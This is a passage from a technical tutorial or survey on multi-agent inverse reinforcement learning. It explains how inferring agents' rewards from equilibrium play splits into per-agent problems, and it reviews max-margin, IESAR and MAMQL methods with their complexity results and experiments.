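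This is the single-agent equation for a Q-function, with $\bar R_i$ and $\bar P_i$ in place of $R$ and $P$. So $\bar Q_i$, which we introduced as the value of a one-time deviation, is also agent $i$'s Q-function in its induced MDP. The condition $\bar Q_i(s,a_i) \le V_i^{\pi^E}(s)$ is the usual test for an optimal policy in that MDP. A joint policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when each agent's policy is optimal in its own induced MDP. Inferring one agent's reward then becomes an ordinary single-agent IRL problem, which we call the per-agent problem.

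Solving the per-agent problem gives an averaged reward $\bar R_i$, which has far fewer entries than $R_i$. In the earlier example with 10 states, two agents and 5 actions each, $\bar R_1$ has 50 entries and $R_1$ has 250. If agent 1 plays all of its actions in every state, $\bar R_1$ has 10 degrees of freedom, which are the ambiguity of single-agent IRL. Another 200 come from changes to $R_1$ that average to zero against agent 2's policy and so leave $\bar R_1$ unchanged. These exist only because agent 1's reward can depend on what agent 2 does. Adding the two gives the 210 degrees of freedom counted earlier.

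*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes exact correspondences between games and MDPs from those that only look exact. The reduction treats the other agents as part of the environment, which is valid only when their policies are fixed. It fails during training in which all the agents are learning, because each then faces a changing environment. For the inverse learner, the policies are fixed as long as its data come from a single equilibrium. The policies must also depend only on the current state. If agent 2 reacted to what agent 1 did three steps ago, the current state would not be enough to predict what happens next, and the induced problem would not be an MDP on the original states.

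The same substitution works when states and actions are continuous. In *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019) consider agents that jointly control a physical system, each with a cost that is a weighted sum of known features. They assume that the learner knows the agents' feedback rules or can estimate them. Substituting the other agents' rules into the equations of motion leaves a system that only agent $i$ controls. Substituting them into agent $i$'s features leaves a cost that depends only on the state and agent $i$'s own action. The learner can then estimate each agent's weights separately by maximum likelihood.

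The method was tested in a simulation where two agents apply torques to the same beam to control a ball rolling along it. With noise-free data and a linear version of the system, the estimated weights reproduced the positions and speeds to within 1.3 per cent of their peak values and the torques to within 3.2 per cent. Most of agent 1's weights were close to the true ones, such as 19.4 instead of 20 for the position of the ball. But the weight on the angle of the beam came out at −0.375 instead of 1, so the solution to the per-agent problem got the sign of one preference wrong even though it explained the behaviour well.

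### Why finding an equilibrium does not split

If we instead know the rewards and want to find an equilibrium, we cannot write down agent 1's induced MDP without agent 2's policy, and we cannot work out agent 2's policy without agent 1's. The Nash condition is the same as before, but now the rewards are known and the unknowns are the policies, which appear in every agent's condition.

An obvious idea is to guess one agent's policy, find the best response to it, then find the best response to that, and so on. Each step is a single-agent problem, but the process may never settle. Take the version of the one-state game in which agent 2's rewards have the opposite sign:

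| | Agent 2: L | Agent 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: U** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: D** | 0, 0 | 1, −2 |

If the agents start at (U,L), agent 2 prefers to switch to R. Agent 1 then does better with D, after which agent 2 returns to L, agent 1 returns to U, and the cycle repeats. The agents therefore never reach the equilibrium this way, which is the mixed one we have been using, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/4. An inverse learner that observes these probabilities avoids this cycle because it can write down both agents' equations immediately.

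Complexity theory explains the difficulty more generally. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-agent normal-form game is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for these hardest problems. As *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) points out, a normal-form game is a Markov game with one state and $\gamma = 0$, so finding an equilibrium of a Markov game is at least as hard.

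Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when agents never choose simultaneously. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) shows this for turn-based games, where only one agent has a choice in each state. With a single state, such a game is trivial, since the agent in control takes its best action. With many states and an infinite horizon, finding an equilibrium in which policies depend only on the state is PPAD-hard. The value of an agent's move depends on what others will do in later states, and their choices depend in turn on what that agent will do when it moves again. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves hardness for turn-based games with only two agents and a discount factor of 1/2. With one agent, the problem is an MDP, which linear programming solves in polynomial time.

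This hardness does not carry over to the inverse problem when the learner has the policies. In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) look for parameters of the agents' rewards that minimise the total regret, the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating from the observed policies. No agent's regret is negative, so a total of zero means that every agent is responding optimally. If each agent's regret is a convex function of the parameters, the set of solutions is convex, even when the game's set of equilibria is not. Goktas and colleagues prove that gradient methods can solve the problem in polynomial time, including for finite Markov games. The problem does not always split, because several agents may share parameters. If each agent has its own parameters, the total regret is a sum of the kind in the fourth condition, and the learner can minimise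 each term separately.

The difficulty returns when the learner must also find the policies. Goktas and colleagues also consider a learner that sees only samples of play, or a record in which some actions may be missing, and looks for rewards together with an equilibrium that reproduces the observations. This problem is not convex in general because it includes finding an equilibrium. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it guarantees only a point that small adjustments would not improve to first order, which may not be the best solution.

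### Correlated equilibria

So far the agents have chosen their actions independently in each state. At a road junction, a traffic light makes the drivers' actions depend on each other, which is to everyone's advantage. Game theorists model this with a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a joint action from a distribution $p$ and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying, given what its instruction reveals about the others:

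$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i,a_{-i})\left[R_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - R_i(a_i',a_{-i})\right] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } i,\ a_i \text{ and } a_i'.$$

Even if the agents' actions are strongly dependent, each inequality contains only one agent's reward, so the same proof shows that the feasible set is again a product.

Suppose the light tells driver 1 to go and driver 2 to stop half the time, and the reverse otherwise. Writing driver 1's action first, the constraints on driver 1 are

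$$R_1(\text{go},\text{stop}) \ge R_1(\text{stop},\text{stop}), \qquad R_1(\text{stop},\text{go}) \ge R_1(\text{go},\text{go}).$$

Driver 2 has two similar constraints on $R_2$, and the learner can deal with them separately.

What the learner does need is the joint distribution. Imagine that it records only that each driver goes half the time, and assumes that they choose independently. It would then conclude that driver 1 is indifferent between going and stopping against a driver who goes half the time:

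$$R_1(\text{go},\text{go}) + R_1(\text{go},\text{stop}) = R_1(\text{stop},\text{go}) + R_1(\text{stop},\text{stop}).$$

If driver 1 gets 1 for crossing safely, −10 for a crash and 0 for waiting, the left side is −9 and the right side is 0, so the learner would reject the true reward. The induced MDP must also account for the dependence between the drivers' actions, since driver 2's next action depends on the signal that driver 1 sees. If the learner can see the signals too, it can include them in the state, which makes the drivers' actions independent given the state.

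Lin and colleagues extend the constraints to two-agent Markov games as they did for the Nash condition, by replacing $R_i$ with the Q-function $Q_i^\pi$ in each state. The inequalities remain linear, and each contains only one agent's reward. Lin and colleagues also derive conditions for other kinds of equilibrium, and most of these conditions separate by agent too.

| Solution concept | What it requires | Reward in each inequality |
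|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | No agent gains by deviating alone | $r_i$ |
| Correlated equilibrium | No agent gains by disobeying its instruction | $r_i$ |
| Adversarial equilibrium | Nash, and no agent loses when another deviates | $r_i$ |
| Coordination equilibrium | Nash, and no joint action would give any agent more | $r_i$ |
| Team optimum | No joint action would give a higher total | $r_1 + r_2$ |

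Correlated equilibria are easy to compute in a normal-form game with known rewards, because the constraints are also linear in $p$. The problem is much harder in Markov games, where agents must account for future rewards. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* considers a weaker concept, in which an agent must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing its instruction. Finding a good approximation that holds from every state and depends only on the current state is PPAD-hard, even when there are only two agents and only one influences the transitions. Every correlated equilibrium also satisfies the weaker concept, so finding a correlated equilibrium under the same conditions is at least as hard. The inverse constraints are linear in the rewards in all of these cases.

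However, linear constraints do not guarantee that the problem splits by agent. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) study correlated equilibria in one-shot games where each agent's reward is a weighted sum of features. The features can differ between agents, but the unknown weights are the same for everyone. Each agent's regret is linear in the weights, so the constraints are still linear. But they all apply to the same weights, so what the learner finds out from agent 1 changes what it can infer about agent 2.

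### When the structure of the game is unknown

Each agent's reward function can still have many unknowns after the problem is split by agent. With 20 agents and two actions each, a one-shot game has $2^{20}$ joint actions, so each agent has more than a million unknown rewards. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, avoid this by studying succinct games, in which a few parameters determine an agent's rewards. In a graphical game, for example, an agent's reward depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours in a graph. If every agent has two actions, an agent with three neighbours has $2^4 = 16$ reward parameters, however many other agents there are.

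Write $v_i(o)$ for the parameter that gives agent $i$'s reward from outcome $o$. In a graphical game, an outcome is a combination of actions by the agent and its neighbours. At a Nash equilibrium, the constraint for a played action $a_i$ and an alternative $a_i'$ becomes

$$\sum_o v_i(o)\left[\Pr(o \mid a_i) - \Pr(o \mid a_i')\right] \ge 0,$$

where the probabilities come from the other agents' policies. If the learner can compute these probabilities efficiently, it has a linear programme of manageable size. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show how to do so for most of the standard families of succinct games, and they treat correlated equilibria in the same way. Their programme minimises a sum of one penalty per agent, subject to constraints that each contain one agent's parameters, so it splits into separate programmes unless the user adds something to link them. In their scheduling games, where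 agents assign jobs to machines, something does: the running time of a given job on a given machine must be the same in every agent's reward. This ties the agents together, but the constraints are still linear and the problem is still easy.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers give a polynomial-time solution to the problem they call Inverse-Utility, in which the learner knows the structure of each game and has to find the rewards. In the same paper, they prove that a different problem, Inverse-Game, is NP-hard for graphical games, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In Inverse-Game, the learner observes equilibria of several games and receives a list of candidate structures for each. It has to choose a structure for every game and find rewards that explain the behaviour in all of them.

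The hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in which the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". Each variable becomes an agent with the actions T and F, and an extra agent 0 has only one action. Each clause becomes a game whose unknown graph links agent 0 to exactly one of the three agents in the clause. In the game for the clause above, agents 1 and 3 play T and agent 2 plays F.

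An agent has one pair of rewards for when it has a link to agent 0 and another for when it does not. An agent has no link in the games whose clauses do not mention it, and the construction makes it play T in one of these games and F in the others, so it must be indifferent between T and F without a link. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require that every agent with a choice cares about its action in at least one situation, since otherwise constant rewards would explain any behaviour under any graph. Each of these agents must therefore strictly prefer either T or F when it has a link. If the learner links agent 2 to agent 0 in the example, agent 2 must prefer F. The learner then cannot link agent 2 in any game where it plays T, because an agent's rewards are the same in all the games. Choosing graphs that explain all the behaviour therefore means picking one true alternative from each clause without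 contradiction, which amounts to solving the 3-SAT problem.

With $m$ clauses, there are $3^m$ ways to choose the graphs. For any one choice, the learner can easily check whether suitable rewards exist, one agent at a time. The search over choices is the hard part, and it also couples the agents, because linking agent 0 to agent 2 in a game rules out linking agent 0 to agent 1 or 3 in that game.

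One lemma in the paper refers to Inverse-Game where it almost certainly should refer to Inverse-Utility. It states that the problem can be solved efficiently whenever the probabilities above are easy to compute. They are easy to compute in graphical games, so the lemma as written conflicts with the hardness theorem, and the argument leading up to it takes the structure as given. The inverse problem for Markov games also corresponds to Inverse-Utility, because the learner knows the states, actions and transition rule and allows each reward to depend on the whole joint action, so there is no graph to search for.

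## How do algorithms learn one agent's reward at a time?

Because the feasible set is a product of per-agent sets, an algorithm can solve for one agent's reward at a time. For each agent, it still needs the other agents' policies and has to pick one reward from a set that usually contains infinitely many. The methods below differ mainly in how they do this.

### Choosing the reward with the largest margin

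Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems*, assume that the learner knows every agent's policy and that the agents play a Nash equilibrium. They show that the learner can then solve for each agent's reward independently, much as in the single-agent case.

To choose among the feasible rewards, they use a max-margin criterion like Ng and Russell's, which favours rewards that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. Lin and colleagues write the problem for agent 1 as

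$$\max_{r_1}\ \sum_s \min_{a_1} \left[(B_{\pi^E} - B_{\pi^E \mid a_1})\, D_{\pi^E}\, r_1\right](s) \;-\; \lambda \lVert r_1 \rVert_1$$

subject to the Nash constraints on $r_1$. The expression in square brackets is $V_1(s) - \bar Q_1(s,a_1)$, the agent's loss from deviating once to $a_1$. The minimum picks out the most tempting alternative in each state, and the sum adds up these smallest losses. The last term penalises the absolute size of the rewards, which favours solutions with many zeros.

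The minimum in the formula must exclude the observed action, whose loss is always zero, and the entries of $r_1$ need a size limit, as in Ng and Russell's version. Without that limit, doubling the reward would double the objective, so the best value would be either zero or infinite. With these two changes, the problem is a linear programme, and agent 2 has a separate one of the same form.

Take the one-state game again, with agent 1 always playing U and agent 2 playing L a quarter of the time. Agent 1's loss from switching to D is

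$$\tfrac14 R_1(U,L) + \tfrac34 R_1(U,R) - \tfrac14 R_1(D,L) - \tfrac34 R_1(D,R).$$

Suppose that every entry must lie between −1 and 1 and that $\lambda = 1/2$. A non-zero entry then outweighs its penalty only if its coefficient exceeds 1/2 in absolute value. The programme therefore returns 1 for (U,R), −1 for (D,R) and 0 for the other two entries. Under this reward, agent 1 prefers U when agent 2 plays R, whereas it prefers D under the rewards in the table we used for this game, which are also feasible.

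The criterion breaks down when agents randomise, because the loss from a played action is zero under any feasible reward. If agent 1 plays all of its actions in every state, the objective contains only the penalty, and the programme returns the zero reward. This is less of a problem with a single agent, which always has an optimal policy that plays one action per state, but some games have only mixed equilibria.

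According to Lin and colleagues, the original method also restricts what the rewards can depend on. In one place they describe the restriction as ruling out any dependence on the other agents' actions, and in another as allowing dependence on the state alone. Under the stricter version, the Nash constraints become

$$(G_{\pi^E} - G_{\pi^E \mid a_i})(I - \gamma G_{\pi^E})^{-1} R_i \ge 0,$$

where $G_{\pi^E \mid a_i}$ contains the transition probabilities when agent $i$ always takes $a_i$ and the others follow their observed policies. This is Ng and Russell's inequality with transition probabilities averaged over what the other agents do.

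The restriction removes much of the ambiguity. In the earlier game with two agents, 10 states and 5 actions each, agent 1 has 10 unknown rewards instead of 250, while the number of constraints stays at 40. An agent's reward can still depend on where the others are, if the state records their positions, but not on what they do in the current step. This excludes the one-shot Stag Hunt, where the reward for hunting stag depends on the other hunter's choice. Lin and colleagues remove the restriction by giving $r_1$ an entry for every joint action, as in the programme above.

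They also tested this extended version on two small grid games, in which two agents walk to their home squares and block each other if they try to enter the same cell. The learner received the exact equilibrium policies. They rescaled the learned rewards to run from 0 to 1 and measured their error against the true rewards. When the agents played the Nash equilibrium with the highest total value, the extended version's error was about 0.10 in both games. The error was 0.27 and 0.28 for a Bayesian single-agent method that treats the other agent as part of the environment, and zero for Lin and colleagues' own method.

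These results provide little evidence on whether to infer the rewards separately or together. The Bayesian method treats the other agent's policy as fixed, so it also solves a separate problem for each agent. It differs from Reddy and colleagues' method in the rewards it allows and how it chooses among them. Lin and colleagues' method combines the two agents' rewards in one programme, because it searches for rewards that give the observed equilibrium a high total value. However, they attribute its accuracy partly to strong prior information about the game and to tuning.

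Lin and colleagues had agents plan with the learned rewards and play each other in a simplified soccer game. One agent used the max-margin reward, and its opponent used a reward learned by assuming an adversarial equilibrium. The max-margin agent never won in any of 18 settings, each with 5,000 games. With the most informative prior, its opponent won 25 to 50 per cent of games, depending on the rules for losing the ball, and tied the rest. With the least informative prior, neither agent won. The prior therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

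### Reducing the game to single-agent problems

The max-margin programme needs a list of all states and joint actions, which limits it to small games. Fu and colleagues turn the split into a general recipe, the inverse equilibrium single-agent reduction (IESAR), which works with any suitable single-agent method:

1. Estimate every agent's policy from the recorded play, for example by behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict an agent's action from the state.
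2. Pick an agent $i$ and hold the other agents' policies fixed, which gives agent $i$'s induced MDP.
3. Run single-agent IRL in this MDP to obtain $\hat R_i$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other agents.

A more common approach is to guess the rewards of all the agents, compute an equilibrium, compare it with the observed behaviour and adjust the guess. Each round requires finding an equilibrium, which is hard. The solver may also find a different equilibrium from the one the agents played, which makes a correct guess look wrong. IESAR only has to solve single-agent problems, and it does not require the game to have a unique equilibrium. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) describes a similar loop that can run in parallel for all agents, but it relies on inferred beliefs about what each agent's teammates are trying to do.

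For step 3, Fu and colleagues represent the reward by a function with parameters $\theta$, such as a neural network, and solve

$$\min_{\lVert\theta\rVert \le c}\ \max_{\pi_i}\ \left[J_\theta(\pi_i) - J_\theta(\pi_i^E)\right],$$

where $J_\theta(\pi_i)$ is the expected discounted total that agent $i$ earns from the start of the game if it follows $\pi_i$ and the others follow their observed policies. The algorithm alternates between the two players of this artificial game. It improves the policy for several steps under the current reward, then changes the reward to favour the observed policy over the current one.

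The maximum is agent $i$'s regret, which is at least zero. Every reward that makes the observed policy optimal from the start of the game gives zero regret and so minimises the objective, including the zero reward. Fu and colleagues therefore need a stronger property to say anything useful about the result.

### Utility matching

The property they use is about behaviour. Let $\hat\pi_i$ be a policy that a reinforcement learning algorithm returns for the learned reward $\hat R_i$, and let $\mathcal R$ be a class of possible rewards. The IRL and reinforcement learning algorithms are together $\varepsilon$-utility matching if, for every such $\hat\pi_i$,

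$$\max_{R \in \mathcal R} \left|J_R(\hat\pi_i) - J_R(\pi_i^E)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The new policy earns almost the same as the observed one under every reward in the class $\mathcal R$. It therefore does almost as well under the true reward, as long as that reward is in $\mathcal R$, even though we do not know which one it is. The zero reward generally fails this test, since an agent that optimises it may follow a policy that earns far less than the observed one under other rewards.

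One way to match utilities is to match features. Suppose that every reward in $\mathcal R$ is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from the kerb, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. A policy's return is then the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. If each total is within $\varepsilon$ of the observed one, the policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the observed return for every reward in $\mathcal R$.

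Randomised behaviour also causes problems here. In a one-shot version of our example, agent 1 plays U with probability 2/3. Under every feasible reward it is indifferent between U and D, so always playing U is also optimal. But under a reward of 1 for U and 0 for D, the observed policy earns 2/3 on average and always playing U earns 1, so if $\mathcal R$ contains this reward, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 1/3. The reinforcement learning algorithm could reduce this gap only by choosing U and D in the right proportions, and no feasible reward favours those proportions. The guarantees below are therefore most useful for pure equilibria, unless the algorithms assume some noise in the agents' choices.

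### Strong rationality

Utility matching concerns one agent. Waugh and colleagues introduced a corresponding condition for several agents, called strong rationality. Their problem was to predict a joint policy without knowing the agents' true rewards, which makes it impossible to check directly whether the prediction is close to an equilibrium. They therefore required the prediction to be at least as stable as the observed behaviour under every possible reward. Fu and colleagues apply the condition to Nash equilibria and allow an error of $\varepsilon$:

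$$\text{Gap}(\hat\pi; R_1,\dots,R_n) \le \text{Gap}(\pi^E; R_1,\dots,R_n) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } R_1,\dots,R_n \in \mathcal R,$$

where Gap is the Nash gap. (Their definition of regret has its sign reversed in print, but the results they report treat it as a loss, as here.) If the observed agents are at an equilibrium of their true rewards, the right-hand side equals $\varepsilon$ for those rewards, so the prediction is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of them.

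Waugh and colleagues apply the condition to every list of rewards, even though only one is the true one, because the learner does not know which one it is. If the prediction is less stable than the observed behaviour under some list, agents with those rewards would prefer the observed behaviour, and they could be the real agents.

In their own method, Waugh and colleagues impose strong rationality directly on the prediction, without choosing a reward first. They work with correlated play in one-shot games, where the rewards are weighted sums of features. Strong rationality must hold for infinitely many weights, but they prove that it is equivalent to a finite set of linear constraints. For every deviation from the predicted behaviour, the resulting change in expected features must be a weighted average of the changes that result from deviating from the observed behaviour. Many predictions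 satisfy these constraints, so Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy (the most random one). They prove that this choice minimises the worst-case prediction error, measured by the logarithmic loss.

### What the reduction guarantees

Fu and colleagues prove two main results about IESAR. The first, Theorem 4.1, holds in any Markov game. If the single-agent algorithms are $\varepsilon$-utility matching in each induced MDP, the observed joint policy is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium under the learned rewards.

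The proof applies utility matching to the learned reward. Let $\hat\pi_i$ be optimal for $\hat R_i$ when the other agents behave as observed. Since $\hat R_i$ is in the class $\mathcal R$, the observed policy earns within $\varepsilon$ of what $\hat\pi_i$ earns under $\hat R_i$. No policy earns more than $\hat\pi_i$, so agent $i$ can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by deviating from its observed policy. The same is true of every other agent.

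This is an approximate version of the result that each agent's reward can come from its own feasible set. It does not establish what would happen if agents optimised the learned rewards.

In a one-shot game, suppose each agent has a policy that is optimal for its learned reward against the others' observed policies. By Theorem 4.2, the joint policy $\hat\pi$ formed from these policies is $2n\varepsilon$-strongly rational, where $n$ is the number of agents. So if the observed agents were at a $\delta$-equilibrium of their true rewards, $\hat\pi$ is a $(2n\varepsilon + \delta)$-equilibrium of those rewards.

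| | Theorem 4.1 | Theorem 4.2 and its corollary |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | observed | produced by the learned rewards |
| Nearly an equilibrium of | the learned rewards | the true rewards |
| Games | any Markov game | one-shot games |
| Error | $\varepsilon$ | $2n\varepsilon + \delta$ |

The second proof is harder because utility matching compares two policies for one agent while the others behave as observed, but in $\hat\pi$ every agent's policy may have changed. In a one-shot game, the other agents' policies affect an agent's problem only by changing its reward averaged over their actions. Fu and colleagues assume that $\mathcal R$ contains all of these averaged rewards. Replacing one agent's observed policy with its new one then changes any agent's expected reward by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do.

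We can therefore get from $\pi^E$ to $\hat\pi$ by replacing one policy at a time. Each replacement changes agent $i$'s return by at most $\varepsilon$, so all $n$ replacements change it by at most $n\varepsilon$. The highest return agent $i$ could get by deviating depends only on the other $n-1$ policies, so it changes by at most $(n-1)\varepsilon$. The Nash gap is the largest difference between these two quantities for any agent, so it grows by at most $(2n-1)\varepsilon$, which Fu and colleagues round up to $2n\varepsilon$.

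This argument holds only if agents do not influence each other's dynamics. In a Markov game, changing one agent's policy changes which states the others reach. Utility matching holds in the MDP induced by the observed policies, but it may not hold in the MDP that results from the change.

In a small example, a traveller (agent 1) arrives at a barrier and can pay or slip through. Paying gives the traveller 0 and ends the game. Slipping through gives the traveller 1, and a guard (agent 2) then chooses whether to impose a fine of 5 or look away. The guard gets 1 for imposing the fine and 0 for looking away. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a traveller who expects the fine would get $1 - 0.9 \times 5 = -3.5$ by slipping through, which is worse than paying. So it is an equilibrium for the traveller to pay and the guard to fine anyone who slips through.

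Since the traveller always pays, the guard never acts. In the guard's induced MDP, fining and looking away therefore have the same return from the start of the game under every reward, and a learned guard who looks away satisfies utility matching with $\varepsilon = 0$. But against this guard, the traveller could gain 1 by slipping through, so the learned policies are not an equilibrium of the true rewards. A bound of $2n\varepsilon$ would be zero here, so Theorem 4.2 cannot extend to all Markov games. More data from the same equilibrium would not help, because the guard never acts in it.

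### The Keep-Away experiment

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that agents in Markov games usually affect each other's dynamics. To see whether IESAR works despite this, they tested it on Keep-Away, a simulated game with continuous movement. Agent 1 tries to reach a landmark, and agent 2 tries to push it away. Agent 1 loses reward in proportion to its distance from the landmark, and agent 2 gains reward as that distance grows. Agent 2 is also meant to have a small incentive to stay near the landmark, so the game is not exactly zero-sum. Both agents start at random positions, and each game lasts 25 steps.

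The demonstrations came from neural-network policies trained on the true rewards until they reached an approximate equilibrium. Fu and colleagues compared IESAR with behavioural cloning, which learns no rewards, and with MA-GAIL, which learns all the agents' policies jointly. They estimated the maximum regret of each method's joint policy, which is its Nash gap under the true rewards. To do this, they trained each agent further and measured how much it gained. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs.

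| | Maximum regret | Agent 1's return | Agent 2's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.011 ± 0.013 | −3.84 ± 0.05 | 0.05 ± 0.04 |
| Cloning | 0.032 ± 0.038 | −3.87 ± 0.14 | −0.03 ± 0.14 |
| MA-GAIL | 0.033 ± 0.026 | −3.94 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.13 |
| IESAR | 0.067 ± 0.063 | −6.50 ± 1.90 | −0.12 ± 1.66 |
| Random play | 41.3 ± 9.1 | −37.5 ± 13.0 | −4.1 ± 15.9 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the three learning methods perform about equally well, and the regrets support this. IESAR's regret is twice that of the other two, but all three are tiny compared with the regret of random play, and the differences between them are within the variation between runs.

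Agent 1's mean return was −6.50 under IESAR, compared with −3.84 for the expert, while cloning and MA-GAIL came within 0.1 of the expert. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 1.90, the standard error of IESAR's mean is about 0.6, so the difference of 2.66 is unlikely to be due to chance. IESAR's returns also varied much more from run to run.

Agents can have low regret and still earn a poor return if they have settled into a different equilibrium. In an exactly zero-sum game, two joint policies with regrets this small would have almost the same returns, so agent 2's extra incentive would have to explain the difference. The incentive may be large enough to do so. If the distance terms in the two rewards cancel, the sum of the agents' returns is the contribution of this incentive, and it falls from about −3.8 for the expert to −6.6 under IESAR. Alternatively, the regret estimates may be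 too low. Fu and colleagues note that they depend on how well the further training works, and gradient steps can miss a better policy that is very different from the current one. The results are consistent with either explanation.

The experiment shows that the reduction can produce near-equilibrium behaviour, by the measure used, in a game its theory does not cover. It does not show that IESAR reproduces the expert's behaviour as well as the alternatives do. Cloning had the lowest regret of the three methods and the best return for agent 1, so learning rewards brought no benefit in this game, where nothing changed between training and testing. Fu and colleagues base their case for learning rewards on other experiments, in which an agent meets new opponents. They also argue that IESAR saves computation by avoiding an equilibrium solver, but they report only regret and returns for Keep-Away.

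### Learning a marginal Q-function for each agent

IESAR estimates all the policies first and then learns the rewards. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, combine these steps in a method called MAMQL. For each agent, MAMQL trains a neural network to represent the Q-function averaged over the other agents' actions. This is the $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$ of the earlier sections, except that the agents are now noisy. Agent $i$ plays each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \bar Q_i(s,a_i))$, where a larger $\lambda$ means less noise. One function therefore gives both the agent's policy and, by rearranging the equation for Q-values, its averaged reward:

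$$\bar R_i(s,a_i) = \bar Q_i(s,a_i) - \gamma\, \mathbb E\left[V_i(s')\right].$$

The value $V_i$ includes a bonus for randomness. When $\lambda = 1$, $V_i$ equals $\log \sum_{a_i} \exp \bar Q_i(s,a_i)$, a smooth version of the maximum.

Since $\bar Q_i$ belongs to a single-agent problem, Haynam and colleagues can take their training objective from IQ-Learn, an existing single-agent method:

$$\min_{\bar Q_i}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\left[V_i(s_0)\right] - \mathbb E_{\text{data}}\left[\phi\left(\bar R_i(s,a_i)\right)\right], \qquad \phi(x) = x - \tfrac{x^2}{4}.$$

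The second term raises the rewards of the demonstrated actions, but only up to a limit, because $\phi$ peaks at $x = 2$. The first term holds down the value of the starting state $s_0$, which stops the method from assigning high Q-values to everything. Haynam and colleagues estimate the first term from games that the agents play with their current policies, so the method needs a simulator as well as demonstrations.

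Computing $\mathbb E[V_i(s')]$ exactly requires averaging over all combinations of the other agents' actions. With four agents and three actions each, there are 27 such combinations for each of agent $i$'s actions. MAMQL uses the next state recorded in the data instead. That state resulted from the other agents' demonstrated behavior, so the estimate is biased until the learned policies match that behavior, and it becomes more accurate as they approach it. The other agents' policies also keep changing during training, so the guarantees for IESAR, which holds them fixed, do not carry over directly.

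In the last step, MAMQL learns a reward for joint actions by training a second network $\hat R_i(s,a)$ so that its average over the other agents' actions matches $\bar R_i(s,a_i)$. As with the Nash constraints, many functions meet this condition, so the learned reward also depends on a regularisation term and on the network.

The experiments cover three simulated settings. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour, or earn six times as much by standing on purple gems at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. In the third, four cars cross a junction and lose reward if they collide. All the demonstrations came from trained agents rather than people. The four baselines were behavioural cloning, IQ-Learn applied to each agent independently, a multi-agent version of IQ-Learn whose Q-functions take all the agents' actions as input, and MA-AIRL, an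 earlier method that learns the agents' rewards jointly. The table shows average returns in 1,000 test games, with a separate result for each agent in Gems.

| | Gems | Overcooked | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 / 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 / 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, joint actions | 11.45 / 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, independent | 8.65 / 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
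| Cloning | 4.55 / 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 / 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL matched the expert at the junction and came close in Gems, but earned only a little over half the expert's reward in Overcooked. It also converged fastest, after 13,000 episodes at the junction, 4,000 in Gems and 10,000 in Overcooked, compared with 45,000, 31,000 and 43,000 for the joint-action version of IQ-Learn. At the junction, that version distinguishes 81 joint actions in each state, while each of MAMQL's Q-functions covers only three actions.

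Cloning did far worse in Overcooked than in Keep-Away, and one reason may be the amount of data. The learning curves for Overcooked stop at 2,000 steps of demonstrations, about 40 full games, although Haynam and colleagues elsewhere give the size of the dataset as 2,000 episodes. Cloning also learns only from the demonstrations, while MAMQL can also train in the simulator.

The reason MAMQL did so much better than independent IQ-Learn is less clear. Once MAMQL replaces the average over the other agents' actions with the recorded next state, its objective for one agent has the same form as IQ-Learn's for that agent's data, and both methods learn a function of the state and the agent's own action. The gap may therefore come from how the other agents behave in the practice games, rather than from the averaging that gives MAMQL its name. Haynam and colleagues report no experiment that separates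 these effects.

They also find that the mean squared error between the learned and true rewards is 3 to 300 times smaller for MAMQL than for the baselines.

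## Does the split hold when agents are only roughly optimal?

Suppose a hunter goes after a stag 99 times in 100 and once, by mistake, goes after a hare. A learner who assumes a Nash equilibrium must conclude that the hunter is indifferent between the two, because an optimal agent never plays an action that it likes even slightly less. MAMQL avoids this conclusion by assuming that agents are noisy and play better actions more often. The learner can then infer from the frequencies how much better one action is than another. The inverse problem still splits by agent, as long as the learner knows how noisy each agent is.

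### Quantal response equilibrium

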